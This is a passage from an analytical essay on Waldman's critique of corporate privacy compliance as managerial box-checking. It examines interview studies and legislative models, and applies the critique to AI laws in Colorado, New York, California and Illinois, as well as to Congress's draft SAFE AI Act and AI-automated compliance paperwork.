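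The later interview studies don't follow people over time in this way, but they show whether staff can see the conflict. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries between February and April 2025. Much of what they heard agrees with Waldman. Eleven interviewees said they rarely or never involved the people whose data was at stake, and twelve had no explicit standard for judging whether an assessment was good enough. Twenty-three described organisational or cultural obstacles, including assessments that dealt with risks to the organisation instead of risks to people.

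But the interviewees themselves called this a problem, so it looks more like compromise than habit. Some also had the power to refuse. One said they block a data use if the risks are too high, and another said they would stop a project. Wairimu and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own professional networks and referrals. Many were consultants, and one employer's routines probably affect consultants less than they affect permanent staff.

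Only four of the 26 described the assessments as a formality or a documentation exercise. That could count against Waldman, or it could mean that the others no longer noticed they were a formality. False consciousness fits either answer, so interviews alone can't settle the matter. Changes in what people do would be better evidence.

The designers in the study by Yao and colleagues also knew they were losing. One recalled managers settling an argument about a cookie banner by ordering the minimum necessary. Several kept arguing anyway, including a consultant who told a client to stop asking users for their birthdays. But the researchers found five of the twelve designers through articles or blog posts they had written about privacy, which a habituated designer is unlikely to write. The consultant did describe something close to habituation in her own past. She and her colleagues had used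 "a lot of tricks" to make people sign up for things, and she decided this was wrong after learning the term "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users. If her memory is accurate, habituation does happen, and people can come out of it.

Workplaces can also make people care more about privacy. In a survey of 156 US developers recruited in mid-2020, Ayalon and colleagues found that those who considered the GDPR more important also tended to see their employers as more supportive of privacy. Developers who saw their employers as supportive had more favourable attitudes to privacy, and those who did reported doing more to protect it. This fits Waldman's view that the workplace shapes what people think, but it suggests that a law can improve the workplace. The evidence is limited because the developers answered all the questions at once, and someone who already cared about privacy might rate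 the law, the employer and their own work more highly. The attitude questions also covered whether only authorised staff should have access to personal information, and a developer could strongly agree with that but see nothing wrong with how much the company collects.

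## What should replace company self-policing, for privacy and for AI?

Waldman would take the job of checking technology companies away from the companies' own employees. When Solove asked him in their interview what a regulator should look for in a privacy programme, Waldman said he could see no way for an internal programme to provide real accountability, and that as a regulator he wouldn't want to rely on one. He would want enough power and money to monitor the company himself, with access to its internal documents and "really tough penalties". Even that wouldn't be enough, he said, because the only way to know whether a programme works is to see whether the company's products "materially protect privacy", however many assessments its staff have completed.

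Waldman rejects collaborative governance, a form of regulation in which companies work out and monitor much of their own compliance under public oversight. Regulators with access to company documents could read the chart on the engineers' desks and its instructions, and see within minutes that the answers were settled in advance. But someone would have to read the documents, and the FTC already brings few privacy cases.

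Judging companies by results is harder because privacy has no agreed unit of measurement. An agency could measure how much location data an app collects, how long the company keeps it and how many other firms receive it. It would still have to decide which of these measures matter and how much is too much. If a statute said only that products must protect privacy, companies would interpret it before any authority did, which is Waldman's complaint about vague rules.

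Bans avoid much of this difficulty. The book's last chapter, "Fighting Back", supports banning technologies that unduly infringe fundamental rights or disproportionately harm marginalised groups. Cofone and Lalande group it with other work calling for bans on particular technologies, such as facial recognition. A company can't satisfy a ban by filling in a form. But lawmakers can only ban what they can define and are willing to give up, and much of the data collection that worries Waldman happens inside products that people want to keep.

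Waldman's other proposals go well beyond privacy law. He told Solove that he wants criminal penalties for privacy invasions and for misrepresentations by managers, the break-up of the largest technology companies, and strong job protection for privacy workers. He also thinks lawmakers should stop expecting privacy law to foster innovation. According to Cofone and Lalande, he also argues in the book that companies should integrate privacy professionals better into design teams and that universities should teach future engineers ethics, humanities and social science.

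Some of these proposals fit poorly with Waldman's diagnosis. If companies co-opt their privacy staff, inviting them to more design meetings will help only where managers act on their objections. Job protection from a statute or a union has a similar limit. It might lead employees who know they are compromising to object more often, but not those who have come to believe that consent buttons are what privacy law requires.

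### What legislatures prefer

Most lawmakers have taken a different approach, combining rights for individuals with compliance work inside companies. Waldman (2021), in *The New Privacy Law*, examined eleven comprehensive privacy bills introduced in Congress since 2018 and forty in the states, and found this combination in almost all of them. Thirty-six would have given people a right to access their own data. Together, the bills would have created sixteen kinds of internal programme, office or practice, including staff training, audits, record-keeping and impact assessments. One bill, the SAFE DATA Act, would have let a professional standards body write its own rules and would have treated companies that followed them as complying with the law.

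Waldman traces the compliance half of this model to the FTC's 2011 settlement with Google, which required the company to set up a privacy programme after it misled users of its social network, Buzz. He grants that the bills ask for more than the older system of privacy policies and "agree" buttons, but his verdict is "Different, yes; substantive, no." He argues that the rights are another form of privacy-as-control, and that the compliance duties let companies decide what the law means in practice.

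Waldman concedes that good management needn't conflict with a law's purpose. Individual privacy rights can also do more than he allows. A person can use a right of access to find out what a company holds about her without relying on its privacy office, and a journalist or researcher can publish what such requests turn up. That wouldn't stop the company from collecting data, but it would give a regulator evidence that didn't come from the company's own reports.

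### Solove's disagreement

Solove thinks that privacy programmes and many provisions of privacy law are "generally a good thing", despite significant shortcomings. He asked Waldman whether the measures were hollow in themselves or companies were carrying them out badly, and whether they could work under better conditions. Waldman replied that "the very approach is flawed" and that good people can't fix it because they work inside corporate structures that co-opt them.

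Solove has a commercial interest in the answer. Through his company, TeachPrivacy, he develops and sells more than 150 computer-based privacy and security training courses, and he co-organises an annual event for privacy professionals. If internal programmes were worthless, much of that training would be too. This doesn't make him wrong, and he gave Waldman's attack on his customers' work a prominent and friendly hearing. He also doesn't think technology companies have too much law to obey. In *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King* (Solove, 2026), he argues that the law lets AI escape rules that others have to follow.

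Solove's and Waldman's positions are closer than they sound. Waldman can accept that a privacy officer who blocks a risky use of data does some good, and still deny that the law should trust a company because it employs such a person. In practice, they disagree about how much credit a regulator should give a company for having a privacy programme. Solove's view supports some credit for a good programme, while on Waldman's view the regulator should ignore the programme and examine the product.

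### From privacy to AI

Waldman developed this argument for privacy law, and other scholars have applied it to AI. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues cite *Industry Unbound* for the claim that companies have reduced data protection to managerial box-checking. They expect companies to do the same with AI laws built on audits, assessments and certifications. They call these tools necessary but inadequate, and say the same of transparency, reducing bias, ethical principles and individual control. For example, an unbiased system can still manipulate people, and an ethics board without authority can't change a design. They want lawmakers to impose duties of loyalty and care, let individuals sue, and prohibit the most dangerous systems. These remedies overlap with Waldman's, although the right to sue relies on courts, and Waldman puts more weight on regulators.

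The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines bans with the kind of rules that Waldman distrusts. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst describe a system of risk tiers that uses bans, risk regulation and self-regulation. They call it a "legal exoskeleton" because hard law surrounds softer technical standards written by private standards organisations. The Act itself gives individuals no right of redress. By Waldman's reasoning, companies should find the bans harder to weaken than the standards, because the bans leave less room for interpretation.

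*An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) makes the best case for keeping the paperwork. An algorithmic impact assessment is a written review of an automated system's likely social effects, made before anyone uses the system. Selbst's diagnosis is close to Waldman's. He expects the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability to interfere with the assessment's first purpose, which is to make developers consider harm early. But assessments also record what developers decided and why. Regulators know little about how design choices lead to harm, and they can learn from these records even if many companies comply only in part. Selbst also thinks assessments could help slowly change the industry's culture, so that companies would eventually need less policing.

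This defence depends on what the documents contain. A file that records which data a company used, which tests it ran and which alternatives it rejected could help a regulator write a better rule, even if the company ignored its own findings. A regulator would learn almost nothing about the product from the chart marked "no". Selbst therefore advises regulators to study how the industry works and to ask for information at natural "pause points" in development. The defence also depends on the government receiving the documents, but under California's new privacy rules the agency routinely gets only a summary.

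His hope for cultural change is the more doubtful part. Waldman's theory predicts instead that people who fill in weak assessments for years will come to think the law requires nothing more. Both men expect repetition to change what employees believe, and the outcome may depend on whether anyone outside the company rejects bad work in the early years.

### Colorado tries one half, then the other

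Colorado's legislature has adopted both halves of the model that Waldman criticises, one after the other. Its 2024 law, the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Loring and Ramsden, *The Regulatory Tide Goes Out*, 2026). They had to carry out impact assessments, run risk management programmes and review their systems every year. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with public reservations, and legislators later postponed its start to 30 June 2026.

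In March 2026 a working group proposed replacing these duties with notices, access to data, correction, record-keeping and human review. Loring and Ramsden attribute the change to compliance costs for small businesses and school districts, fear of driving companies out of the state, and the lack of a matching federal law. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced the replacement on 1 May, the House passed it by 57 votes to 6, and the Senate gave final approval by 34 to 1. Polis signed it on 14 May. The 2024 duties therefore never took effect, and nobody can know whether companies would have weakened them in practice.

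Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. A company must tell people that it uses such a tool, but a prominent public notice, which can be a link, is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has thirty days to explain the tool's role. The person can then ask the company to correct inaccurate data and to have a human review the decision. The law excludes advertising, search and content moderation, so it does not cover much of the business that Waldman studied. It also leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who until 2030 must usually give a company sixty days to fix a violation before suing. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced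 by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Waldman's criticism of privacy bills suggests he would like neither version. The 2024 law relied on companies to examine themselves, and the 2026 law relies on individuals to notice a bad decision and challenge it. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, identifies another weakness of laws built on individual control. AI can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, so people can't know what they are revealing when they share it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives people no right to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A rejected applicant therefore has the right to correct a wrong salary in her file, but not the score a system calculated from it.

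Human review is the most promising part of Colorado's statute by Waldman's standard, because it can change a result. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not simply default to the system's output. A regulator could test this by asking how often reviewers reach a different decision from the system. But companies have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado's legislators thus wrote into the statute the kind of business aim that, in Edelman's account of employment law, managers introduced as they carried the law out.

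### Laws for the most powerful AI

Other laws apply to developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027 and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks but allows 15 days for incident reports. These laws mainly address serious accidents and misuse, so applying Waldman's standards to them is an inference from his work on privacy.

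A published framework resembles a privacy policy because the company writes the promises by which others will judge it. Incident reports come closer to judging companies by results, because they describe actual events. California also protects whistleblowers, which is a partial version of the job security Waldman wants for privacy staff. The penalties are much smaller than those he wants. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum would be less than 0.2 percent of a covered company's revenue, compared with 4 percent under the GDPR.

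Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028 and is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). An outside auditor can find what a company's staff overlook or keep quiet about. But the FTC's privacy settlements also required independent assessors, and Google's assessor relied on Google's own answers. The Illinois audits will come closer to Waldman's remedy if the auditors test the models and interview staff instead of only checking that the company followed its framework.

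The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress comes closest, because it would combine continuing public monitoring with liability for results. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). But it is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take eighteen months to start. Evaluators who work inside a company might also come to share its outlook, or avoid raising objections to stay on good terms with the staff they depend on.

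Judging companies by results also works less well for frontier AI. A regulator can measure how much data an app collects this month and order the company to collect less. If the feared result is a catastrophe, the regulator has to act before it happens. That means relying on tests made before release, so procedure matters more here than in Waldman's account of privacy. His argument still applies to who should run the tests and who should see the results.

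### When the paperwork is almost free

Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, argues that AI will soon reduce the cost of compliance paperwork to almost nothing. Ohm, who reviewed Waldman's book favourably, examines the EU's AI Act and finds that language models can already do much of the work it requires, such as summarising datasets, assessing risks and writing technical documentation. He cites reports that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. His estimate leaves out the cost of changing a product or giving up a practice, as when a police department has to stop using facial recognition and find another way to investigate crimes.

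Ohm welcomes the change because it removes a common objection to regulation. That objection was still powerful in 2026, when worries about compliance costs helped defeat Colorado's impact assessments. If he is right, legislators could demand detailed assessments even from small companies. Agencies could use the same tools to read full reports, which would ease the shortage of staff time that now limits oversight.

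But paperwork that is easy to produce would also be weaker evidence of effort. When an experienced lawyer spends two weeks on an assessment, it at least shows that the company paid someone to think about the product, whereas a model can produce one in a minute without anyone reading it. The vendors' half-completed forms had already weakened this evidence, and a language model can weaken it further by adding convincing details about a particular product. A regulator could no longer use an assessment's length or polish to judge whether the effort behind it was sincere.

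An AI model with access to a company's code and databases could list what a product collects more reliably than an engineer told by managers to mark every box "no". The list's value would depend on whether an outsider could check it against the product, so automating this paperwork strengthens Waldman's case for giving regulators access.

Ohm also names tasks that AI can't fully take over because the law requires people to deal with one another, such as board or oversight committee review and public consultation. Wairimu and colleagues found that companies already often skip such consultation. To ensure that assessments show real effort, a legislature could require those conversations and let the regulator speak to the people consulted.
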